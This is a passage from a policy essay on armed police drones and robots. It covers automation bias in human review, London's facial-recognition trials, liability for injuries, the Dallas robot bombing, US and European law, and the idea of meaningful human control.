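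Several conditions can make automation bias worse. Agreeing is quicker than checking, so operators under time pressure are more likely to agree. If many alerts arrive at once, each gets less attention, and an operator with a blurry picture has little basis for questioning the software's answer. Operators may also fear blame. An operator who approves a mistaken shot can say that the software recommended it, but if one overrides a warning about a man who then hurts someone, there will be a record that the software was right.

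Nobody seems to have tested how people approve shots at protesters. The best evidence from policing comes from live facial recognition in London, where software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist. When it finds a match, an officer reviews the two images, and colleagues on the street stop the person if the match looks right. An armed machine that picks a target and waits for approval would follow the same sequence, but a reviewer's mistake would have much worse consequences.

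### Forty-two matches in London

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, describe the last six of ten test deployments, held between June 2018 and February 2019. Researchers sat with the officers in the control room, talked to the teams on the street, attended the briefings and analysed 42 matches.

| What happened to the match | Number |
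|---|---|
| Officers rejected it | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |

Officers therefore stopped the wrong person 14 times out of 22, or 64%. Their review did remove some errors, but at best it caught 16 of 30 known errors, or about half. That figure assumes that all 16 matches they rejected were wrong, which nobody checked.

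Officers accepted the first seven matches, six of which were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third deployment, when the software matched a passer-by to a much older woman. They became more sceptical after that, and in all they rejected 16 of the 35 matches after the first seven.

The officers' instructions don't explain the early acceptance. Officers heard at every briefing that a match alone did not confirm anyone's identity, but at one briefing an officer also told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

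### How a second check made things worse

Fussey and Murray found what they call a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the control room sometimes radioed a person's description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave them time to think and kept the person in sight, but every time they did it, officers then tried to stop the person.

In the last two deployments, officers on the street also had handheld devices that received the matches directly. The police meant this as a second check, but street officers never refused to stop someone the control room had accepted, and they often stopped people the control room had rejected or was still considering. On the final day, street officers made the decision at least five times and were wrong three times.

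One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room judged the match not credible, but only after the officers had stopped him.

Adding a second reviewer reduces mistaken uses of force only if both reviewers must agree. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves force against 10 in every 100 harmless people, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can approve force alone, together they will approve it against 19 in every 100. The police could therefore make mistaken shots more common by adding a second person to an armed drone's control room, if either person can approve a shot alone.

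Officers often had only seconds to decide. In Stratford, the street team stood close to the cameras, so a person who triggered an alert walked past them almost immediately. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer ran after a man. A later comparison of the two images showed that only one face had moles and that the eye colours differed.

Having little to do may be a problem too. The second Stratford deployment produced one match in ten hours, and officers accepted it although it was wrong. Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, suggest that officers are tempted to act on a rare alert because it relieves boredom. They also found that the software's similarity score, a number from 0 to 1, influenced officers. Officers often read high scores aloud, and in several London cases a high score swayed them toward a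 stop.

A hasty stop could also be right. In Soho, one officer was concluding that a match was wrong because the two faces seemed to differ in age, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who proved to be the only verified correct match of the day. More time to think reduces mistakes only if the reviewer is good at the task, and comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. David White and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), found that passport officers who picked faces from a list of candidates selected by software were wrong about half the time and did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did considerably better.

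### What the police figures show up to 2026

The software has become much more accurate. South East Londoner, a local news site, calculated from police records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests from 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer, according to new* (2025) reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in that period.

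Officers did not stop four of the ten people whom facial recognition wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. So reviewers caught at most four of the ten errors. That is no better than in 2019, though ten cases are far too few to compare the rates. Eight of the ten people were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The police fairly call this a very small sample, which is also a reason to keep recording such cases.

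These figures count the alerts themselves, so most of the improvement must have come before the reviewer saw anything. Fussey and Murray's tables suggest that a stricter setting can prevent many mistaken stops. The system raised an alert at a similarity score of 0.55 or more. In Soho and Romford, all nine mistaken stops came from scores of 0.60 or lower, while six of the eight correct stops came from scores of at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops, which the officers' review failed to do, but it would also have lost two correct ones. That threshold is chosen with hindsight from 17 stops.

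The police now use 0.64, though scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable. In the first four deployments listed in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the system scanned about 61,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, none recorded as false. Officers made 15 arrests and took no action in 14 cases, which suggests that they were not simply arresting everyone the software correctly identified. They could talk to the person and check the records first, which an operator deciding whether to fire a sponge round usually can't do.

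Greater accuracy also makes the reviewer's job harder in one way, because false alerts become rare. With about ten alerts per deployment and ten false ones in a year, an officer would see one false alert in roughly 20 deployments. Someone who accepted every match without looking would be right more than 99% of the time and might work for months before anyone noticed. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, describes a trial that gave officers even less to review. Rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology.

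Some errors are also hard for anyone to see. The software mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. A family resemblance that misleads the software may also mislead a reviewer, so the second check can fail when the first one does. Thompson and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the force's 2024 policy in court. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld it in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They ruled on whether the policy was lawful, not on how well officers check matches.

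In a recent pilot in Croydon, staff monitored fixed cameras remotely, which put them closer to the position of a drone operator. The Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* describes a false alert there that led to a stop. The remote check had presumably failed, but the officers standing in front of the person quickly realized the mistake and let the person go. If the approval had released a projectile instead of sending an officer, nobody could have corrected the mistake.

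The same announcement claims that no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but Fussey and Murray recorded a false alert in December 2018 that arguably did. Officers in Soho stopped a person after the alert, found that the person was wanted for something else and made an arrest. The police may attribute the arrest to the other offence, but the officers would not have stopped the person without the false alert.

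### When a human check makes a bad tool acceptable

British rules already required a person to be involved. The government's code for surveillance cameras called for human intervention before any facial recognition decision that affects someone, and data protection law restricts significant decisions based only on automated processing. An officer had approved each of the 14 mistaken stops, so the police could say they had met the requirement.

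Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, thinks this problem is general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software. His argument has two steps:

1. Research suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They struggle to judge how good an algorithm's advice is and to tell when they should override it.
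2. The policies nonetheless reassure the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools that they might otherwise have had to fix or give up. When a tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching.

Green would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that it is appropriate to use an algorithm for the decision and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it if they chose.

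The second step matters more for armed machines. Suppose a legislature would ban a drone that fires at anyone its software flags, but allows the same drone if an operator must first press "approve". If operators catch half of the software's errors, the approval rule halves the drone's mistakes, but without the rule the drone would have been banned and made none. The rule protects people only if police would otherwise have used something at least as bad.

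Human review can still be useful. Catching half of the errors is a real benefit where police already use the tool, and a legislature could demand evidence and still conclude that review is worth having. Green's argument is strongest against assuming that a person can do the job just because one is present.

### Five and a half seconds each

Suppose the crowd detector in the earlier example flags about 220 people in 20 minutes and one operator reviews them all. The operator has about 5.5 seconds for each person (1,200 seconds ÷ 220). In that time the operator has to find the person on the screen, see what they are doing, look at who is nearby, consider whether a warning would be enough, and decide.

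The number of operators needed is:

*operators* = *flags* × *seconds per check* / *seconds available*

If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the march needs 5.5 operators working without breaks, so at least six in practice. One operator taking 30 seconds per check would finish 40 checks in the 20 minutes and leave 180 flags unchecked. Most of those flags would be useless by then, since force is lawful only against what someone is doing now.

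Real alerts also arrive in clusters. The last day in Romford had only 16 alerts, but two of them came a minute apart, and the control room was too busy with one to deal properly with the other.

About 200 of the 220 flags in the example are wrong. If the operator caught half of the errors, as London officers did at best, police would still fire at about 100 peaceful people. The comparison is rough, because judging violence isn't the same as matching faces, but an operator with 5.5 seconds to decide is unlikely to do much better.

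Better software would help here too, by giving the operator fewer errors to catch and more time to check each flag. If the detector wrongly flagged only one peaceful person in a thousand, the operator would have about 29 flags to check and 41 seconds for each.

### Approving a suggestion or judging first

An operator can either review the software's suggestion or make a judgment before seeing it. In the first case, the operator looks at a man the software has already boxed and labelled "violent", and says yes or no. In the second, the operator watches the man without the label, records a decision and only then sees the software's answer.

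London officers were approving matches made by facial recognition. Fussey and colleagues point out that an officer who recognizes a wanted man forms the suspicion himself, whereas an officer using facial recognition interprets one that began with the computer. Computer Weekly describes their paper as part of a growing body of research suggesting that starting from the computer's match weakens human review.

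In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings were less likely to agree with them, and took no longer. But they were less likely to agree even when the AI was right, and they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

In *To Trust or to Think?* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice, including having them decide first. The task was a low-stakes one, choosing ingredients for healthier meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply explaining the AI's reasoning did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

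People can also judge for themselves first and then defer to the machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had more than 500 people play the operator of an armed drone. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall the mark on one of them and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with their choice at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds more often than not, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

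Trained specialists resisted wrong AI advice much better in a study by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

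The two studies probably differ in large part because the pathologists had relevant training and an image to check, while the drone players had only a fading memory. A police operator could be in either position. An operator who can replay the last ten seconds can check the footage when the software's assessment differs from their own, but one who only glimpsed a raised arm before the crowd closed around it has to rely on memory.

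Training in the limits of AI doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors access to a language model's advice on six cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others.

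Judging first is also harder to arrange for a crowd than for an X-ray, since the operator looks at one man among ten thousand only because the software has flagged him. Police could hide the label and mix flagged people with others chosen at random. But if they added one random person for every flag, the operator in the earlier example would have 2.7 seconds for each person.

### When reviewers do catch mistakes

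Police in Wales used similar facial recognition software and rejected far more of its matches. Around the Champions League final in Cardiff in 2017, the system produced 2,632 alerts, and operators judged only 78 (3%) credible. At later Welsh events they accepted 80 of 268.

Operators in Cardiff dismissed 2,554 matches, which suggests that a large number of alerts does not always lead to careless approval. The pictures on the first Welsh watchlist were often poor, so the software made many mistakes and operators learned to distrust it. Officers in London always settled disagreements by trying to stop the person, but officers in Wales did not. Still, nobody knows how many of the dismissed matches were wanted people, and operators who distrust the software may reject correct matches as quickly as wrong ones.

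Stronger evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored each call for risk and staff decided whether to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had other information, including what the caller had told them, and could notice when a score didn't fit.

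*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, offers similar evidence. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

Approval is therefore most likely to be more than a formality when the operator has information that the software lacks and has time to use it. An officer near the crowd may have heard the man shout that he was trying to stop a fight. A remote operator who sees only the software's camera feed, with a box already drawn around the man, has much less to add. It also matters what the operator does when unsure. London officers stopped people in doubtful cases, and a conversation or a fingerprint check usually revealed the mistake. An operator who fires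 in doubtful cases will discover a mistake only after someone has been hurt.

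## Who answers for an injury, and which laws apply

Suppose a sponge round from a police drone hits a woman at a march and destroys her eye. She was filming beside a man who had just thrown a bottle. An operator three streets away picked the man as the target and held down the trigger, and tracking software timed the shot. That morning a commander had authorized sponge rounds for the march. The police force had bought the drone from one company, which had bought the software from another.

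The woman may have a claim against each of them, and each claim can fail.

| Who might be responsible | What she would have to argue | Where the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The shot was unnecessary, or careless with her so close | Police can't or won't say who was flying; there is no log; the operator blames the software; the operator has legal immunity |
| Commander | Sponge rounds should not have been allowed there | The commander approved the weapon, not this shot |
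| Police force | Its policy, training or choice of machine caused the injury | She can't get the records that would show a pattern |
| Drone manufacturer | The design was unsafe | The drone worked as designed, and police misused or altered it |
| Software supplier | The tracker slipped from the man to her | The proof is in code and test results that the supplier calls trade secrets |

American law makes claims against commanders and cities particularly hard to win. Under the Supreme Court's *Monell* decision of 1978, a person injured by an officer's constitutional violation must show that a city policy or custom caused it. The city is not liable merely because it employs the officer. Since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), supervisors are liable only for their own misconduct.

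Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari (2023), in *Regulating Police Robots*, suggest assigning responsibility according to how the harm came about. (Friedman is the law professor who chaired Axon's ethics board.)

- If police use a working machine for a wrongful purpose, they are liable, as they would be for an officer's act. The manufacturer may be liable too if it should have foreseen the misuse and failed to build in a lock.
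- If police give the machine a proper task and it malfunctions, a court could presume that the manufacturer was at fault and let it use the machine's data to show otherwise. Police might share the blame if they put the machine where a fault would be dangerous. The example given is a patrol robot of nearly 400 pounds that New York police deployed in the Times Square subway station, among narrow platforms and deep tracks.
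- If the machine completes a proper task in a harmful way that nobody expected, such as catching a robber but injuring bystanders, both might be liable.

The woman's case would depend on why the round hit her. If the tracker jumped from the man to her, the system malfunctioned. If the man ducked, the system worked as intended, and the question is whether the operator should have fired with her so close.

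Isaacs and colleagues also propose that police face more liability as their machines become more autonomous. With self-driving cars, responsibility tends to shift from the driver to the manufacturer as the car takes over. But cars mostly judge where objects are, while police must judge what people intend, and Isaacs and colleagues saw no evidence in 2023 that robots did this better than people. More liability would discourage police from leaving that judgment to machines. The added liability makes more sense for the police force than for the individual operator, who doesn't decide how many alerts to review or how many seconds to spend on each.

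### Gaps that human police already have

Many of these problems exist without any machine. When a line of helmeted officers fires into a crowd, the person hit often can't tell which of them did it. A drone could make the person responsible easier to identify, because an operator may have to log in and the aircraft can record every release. That helps only if police disclose the record, and in Tirana it was still unclear days later who had flown the drones.

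In the United States, injured people also face qualified immunity, which protects officers from paying damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Courts often want an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues cite a case in which a police dog bit a man who was sitting with his arms raised. A court had previously ruled that police may not release a dog on someone lying down, but the court in this case held that the earlier ruling didn't clearly establish the rights of someone sitting.

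The first people injured by a new kind of machine will have the most trouble finding a precedent with similar facts. If judges then dismiss their suits without deciding whether the force was lawful, the next person injured will still have no precedent to cite. Criminal Legal News describes this cycle in lawsuits over drone surveillance.

Isaacs and colleagues expect some injured people to sue manufacturers instead. They also suggest a compensation fund modelled on the American one for vaccine injuries. Manufacturers and police would pay into it at rates based on each product's safety features and past claims, and immunity wouldn't apply. The woman in the example could be paid without proving which of the five was at fault. But the fund wouldn't necessarily establish whether anyone should lose their job, and a rich police force might treat the payments as a running cost.

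When an autonomous machine injures someone, there may be no individual to blame. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be legally difficult to convict an operator for the unpredictable action of a machine that the operator can't understand, and that suing its programmers would be difficult too. A commander may be easier to hold responsible. Amnesty International points to a United Nations principle that makes senior officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, that officers under them were using unlawful force and didn't do all they could to stop it. The principle concerns people, but its reasoning would also apply to a commander who kept a machine flying after it had shot bystanders. It would be harder to apply to the first shooting, when the commander had no earlier one as a warning.

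### Dallas, July 2016

When American police first killed someone by remote control, it was clear who had approved it. On July 7, 2016, about 800 people marched peacefully through Dallas to protest against police killings of Black men. Near the end of the march, Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on the police. He killed five officers and shot his way into a college building, where police trapped him in a hallway. He had cover behind a brick corner, and officers could reach him only by exposing themselves to his rifle.

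Wanebo (2018) reconstructs the standoff in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*. The standoff lasted more than four hours, though the decision to kill Johnson took much less time. Johnson taunted the negotiators, said he had planted bombs and told them he wanted to kill more officers.

1. At around 12:30 a.m., the police chief, David Brown, asked his officers for creative plans to end the standoff.
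2. About 15 minutes later, they proposed putting a bomb on a robot built for bomb disposal.
3. Brown approved the plan on the way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead officers. He told the technicians, "Don't blow up the building," according to the Miami Herald's *Dallas chief ‘would use any tool at my disposal’*.
4. The bomb squad loaded a pound of plastic explosive onto the robot's arm and drove it down the hallway while a negotiator kept Johnson talking.
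5. The detonating cord failed, so the officers used a backup remote detonator. The explosion killed Johnson just before 1:30 a.m.

Brown authorized one bomb against one man, which is much closer to authorizing each discharge than to approving sponge rounds for an afternoon. Even so, up to 45 minutes passed between the proposal and the explosion, and another gunfight broke out in that time. The officers at the detonator had the latest information, and they would have had to call off the detonation if Johnson had put down his rifle.

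No rule covered bombs on robots. Brown later said the idea "had never been tried, never been thought of," the Dallas Observer reported. Police relied on the general American rule on deadly force, which depends on whether the person poses a serious threat to others. Reuters (2016) reported that Brown took personal responsibility for approving the plan. He said he was convinced that hesitating would have given Johnson the chance to harm more officers.

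Prosecutors took the case to a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide in private whether to bring criminal charges. All police shootings there go to one, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. More than 18 months after the killing, the grand jury declined to indict anyone. Grand juries don't publish reasoned opinions, so the decision gave other police forces no guidance on when they could kill someone in the same way. KUT, a Texas public radio station, reported that the ballistic reports, negotiation transcripts and other evidence had been withheld.

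Dallas therefore had a named decision-maker who defended his choice in public, but the public never got a reasoned ruling on it. The killing may well have been lawful. Wanebo, then a law student, proposed a stricter test for cases in which police have time to think. A court would ask how long they had, whether they considered practical non-lethal options, whether the situation was changing, and whether the person was an imminent threat or merely in a position to become one. He thought the bombing was reckless but still reasonable under this test. Police would find it much harder to pass at a protest where the person on the screen is holding a bottle and the operator is not under fire and can use a loudspeaker.

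### San Francisco changes its mind

Six years later, San Francisco tried to set rules before an emergency arose. On November 29, 2022, its elected Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police use robots to deliver explosive charges in extreme cases, to save lives. Only three senior officers could authorize this, according to the department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots.

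The statement classed such a charge as "intermediate" force, but moved it to a higher category if it seriously injured or killed someone. That is an odd way to classify an explosive, because the officer has to decide whether using it is justified before knowing what it will do.

People protested outside City Hall, and a week after the first vote the supervisors unanimously voted to temporarily ban police from using robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). The ban has lasted, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* now states, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The policy also requires police to log every deployment. In June 2026 the supervisors voted 11–0 to let police keep using the equipment.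 Police had 17 ground robots in 2025 and deployed them seven times outside training, always using small ones that officers throw into a building to see inside.

The policy's section on robots doesn't mention less-lethal force, and EFF objects to this gap. A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481, narrows the gap by requiring police to get approval from elected officials before they acquire certain equipment or use it in new ways. That equipment includes weaponized aircraft and vehicles of any kind. San Francisco's police say they have none, so they would probably need another public vote before mounting a pepper-ball launcher on a robot.

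The San Francisco Police Department's draft order on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), would go further by forbidding police to use a drone "as a force option", which would rule out tear gas as well as bombs. If the police adopt it as written, the city will have a stricter written rule for drones than for ground robots, even though tear gas affects a crowd the same way whichever machine delivers it.

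### A reasonable officer who is somewhere else

Americans who accuse police of excessive force usually rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Since *Graham v. Connor* (1989), courts have judged force from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene," not with hindsight. They also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make in tense and uncertain circumstances. These assumptions may not fit a drone operator, who isn't on the scene and may have had ten minutes to watch.

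A court could deal with this in at least two ways. It could imagine an officer standing where the drone is, which would excuse the operator for reacting to a danger that threatened only the drone. Or it could ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the same screen, the same time and no risk of injury. Wanebo's test supports the second approach, and so does *Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment*, a law essay arguing that judges should consider how little a police robot needs to defend itself.

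The second approach seems fairer, but it could reward police forces for using bad equipment. An operator looking at a blurred picture might reasonably mistake a phone for a bottle, so a force that bought a cheap camera could have a better defence than one that bought a good camera.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) partly addresses this problem. An officer near Houston stopped a driver over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the car's doorsill as it began to move, and shot the driver two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was in danger. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach and told courts to consider all the relevant events leading up to the shot. In a drone case, that would include the ten minutes the operator spent watching and any warnings the operator gave or could have given.

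But the Court declined to decide whether it counts against officers if they created the danger themselves, for instance by jumping onto a moving car. It is also unclear whether a court would count it against police if they chose to watch a crowd through a camera with a narrow or blurred view.

This test may not apply to some injuries, because the Fourth Amendment covers only seizures, and police seize someone only if they intend to stop that person. In a Supreme Court example that Wanebo quotes, a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, which isn't a seizure. If a drone's battery fails and the drone falls on a protester, that probably isn't a seizure either, and the protester would have to sue for negligence or a defective product.

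Whether tear gas is a seizure is a harder question, because police use it to make people leave, not to hold them. In *Dundon v. Kirchmeier* (2023), a federal appeals court granted immunity to officers who had used tear gas, water and impact rounds against pipeline protesters in North Dakota, because earlier cases had not clearly established that force used to disperse a crowd is a seizure. Protesters can make other constitutional claims, for example that police were punishing them for their speech, but these require different proof, such as evidence of a retaliatory motive. A drone that drops gas may therefore be harder to challenge under the Fourth Amendment than one that shoots a sponge round at a particular person, even though the gas hurts more bystanders.

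### American laws on armed drones

EFF describes American regulation as lax, but federal law does restrict armed drones. Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids anyone to fly a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without authorization from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation.

The law's definition comes from a criminal statute and covers anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. A gun clearly qualifies, and a launcher for impact rounds probably does, since such rounds have blinded many people. Pepper spray is more doubtful. The rule applies only to aircraft, so it doesn't cover a gun mounted on a tower or robot dog. The FAA can also make exceptions.

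State laws differ mainly in whether they cover less-lethal weapons. North Dakota's 2015 law, which became famous as the first to allow armed police drones, bans only lethal weapons on them. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after a police association lobbied for a change, so the ban does not cover Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets.

Virginia law forbids police to deploy a "weaponized" drone, with a narrow exception for certain facilities, and does not single out lethal weapons. A 2023 Illinois law is more explicit and bars police from equipping drones with firearms, impact projectiles, chemical irritants or any other lethal or non-lethal weapon.

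The Illinois rule is close to what EFF wants for drones, but it doesn't cover ground robots or fixed guns. State bans generally can't bind federal agents, who police some protests. People injured by federal agents also have fewer ways to sue, because the Supreme Court sharply limited constitutional claims for damages against such agents in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022).

### European rules on software, defects and exports

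The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but not ordinary policing. For systems it classes as high-risk, it requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. It also requires providers to make those people aware of automation bias.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The list doesn't mention weapons. Its police uses include lie detectors, profiling, and assessing the reliability of evidence, and a separate entry covers recognizing faces at a distance.

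A lawyer could still argue that some armed drones are on the list, because it includes "emotion recognition," which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Software that inferred from a man's movements that he was about to attack might fit that definition, but software that only kept a weapon pointed at him probably wouldn't. The Act may therefore regulate how a drone identifies a suspect without regulating how it fires on him.

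Europe's new directive on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, would do more for the woman who lost her eye. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts must protect trade secrets, but a supplier can no longer defeat a claim simply by withholding its test results. The woman's claim would still fail if the round went exactly where the operator aimed it, because the product would not have been defective.

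A third European law, the Anti-Torture Regulation (2019/125), bans exports of equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture. It requires a licence to export other equipment that police can use lawfully or abuse, including portable electric-shock weapons, some chemical irritants, and some devices that spread irritants over a wide area. National authorities must refuse a licence if they have reasonable grounds to think the buyer might use the goods for torture or other cruel treatment.

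The regulation doesn't govern what European police do at home, and it gives injured people no legal claim. A seller may also be able to avoid it by exporting the parts separately, because an ordinary drone with no gas dispenser is not riot equipment, and neither is a program that tracks moving people. South Africa had a similar problem with the Skunk, which Desert Wolf sold without its barrels.

### What the Geneva talks would cover

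On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding.

These rules probably won't apply to protest policing. The talks are held under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty on weapons used in war. When governments extended it to civil wars in 2001, they expressly left out "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots." The same amendment lets later agreements under the treaty set their own scope, so governments could include the police. But they normally decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, and the United States and Russia have resisted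 binding rules even for war.

The army's guns in Hebron are a partial exception, because the laws of war also apply in occupied territory. But a soldier chooses each target, so rules on autonomous weapons might not cover those guns.

Human Rights Watch has proposed a treaty that would also cover the police, and it wants governments to negotiate it in a forum that can decide by vote. Until they agree on one, the main international rules for police machines will be the human rights treaties, as interpreted in documents such as the Human Rights Committee's comment on peaceful assembly.

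### Is existing law enough?

Some lawyers think police machines need few new rules, because unlawful force is unlawful whatever delivers it. FindLaw, a legal information site, wrote that it "doesn't matter whether a police officer uses a gun, a fist, or a robot." Legality depends on whether the suspect posed an imminent threat and whether deadly force was warranted. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, quotes an expert who said much the same about Dallas.

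There are good reasons for this view. Laws about particular machines tend to leave gaps, as North Dakota's did when it banned only lethal weapons and Illinois's did when it banned only drones. A law about what police may do to a crowd can avoid such gaps. Section 13652 of California's Penal Code limits the use of impact rounds and chemical agents at protests, whatever police fire them from. Police must first try other methods and give repeated warnings, they may not aim at the head, and only a commander at the scene may authorize tear gas. Legislators wrote the law for officers on foot, but it would also prohibit someone in a distant control room from deciding alone to use tear gas on a march.

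Existing law also gives police some leeway, for reasons that don't always apply to machines. Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain police from rules that empower them. The constraints mostly carry over, since being shot for no reason is just as bad when a drone does it. But some of the powers exist to protect officers. Police may frisk people they stop, for instance, because a hidden knife could kill an officer, and a robot doesn't need that protection. Courts' tolerance for split-second mistakes also makes less sense for an operator who is in no danger. If legislators do nothing, operators may get the same leeway.

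Existing law may also give judges little to compare an operator with. The Court in *Graham* could refer to a reasonable officer because police forces had long experience of what trained officers do. In Governing, a magazine about state and local government, EFF's Matthew Guariglia said of police robots, "There are no standards. There are no policies." Nobody has settled how long an operator should watch before firing, or how many drones one person may control. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* reports that one officer at a command center can run several camera drones at different incidents. If those drones carried weapons, a court would have to decide which screen a reasonable officer would have been watching.

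For a piloted drone, judges could probably resolve these questions case by case, although the first people injured might get no compensation. A machine that chooses its own targets is a bigger problem because, under *Graham*, courts ask what an officer could reasonably have believed about the person who was hit, and no officer believed anything about a person the machine selected. A court could instead judge the commander's decision to deploy the machine, but that decision may have been reasonable at the time even if no reasonable officer would have fired at that person.

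## What authorization would have to involve

A rule that a person must authorize each use of force has to define what counts as authorization. Diplomats and philosophers have worked on this problem since 2013, mostly in the context of war, under the name *meaningful human control*. The term means that people must understand a machine's use of force, decide on it and be able to stop it, rather than merely press a button.

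### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The term became central to the debate on autonomous weapons after Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo from a British non-profit to diplomats meeting in Geneva. Article 36 expected no government to defend a weapon that roamed and killed people without any human control. The harder question was how much control is enough. A person's involvement would not be enough if that person "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information.

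Article 36's main example was a weapon that armies already had. A commander chooses an area and launches the weapon. Its sensors search for something that fits a profile, such as the heat of a tank's engine, and it strikes the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also fit the profile. The commander controls only where and when the weapon searches. That can still be real control if the area is small and the search is short, because the commander can then find out what else is there. Article 36 worried that as sensors improved, armies would let such weapons search larger areas for longer.

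Article 36 (2014) asked governments for an explicit legal requirement for meaningful human control. It was easier to agree on the phrase than on its meaning. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or individual attacks. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, but Article 36 (2016) explained that it had always offered the term as a way to structure the debate, not as the answer.

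The same ambiguity matters in policing. Control over the weapon might mean only command authorization. Control over individual attacks is closer to authorizing each discharge, but it is still looser because one attack in war can involve many shots at many people.

### Responding to reasons

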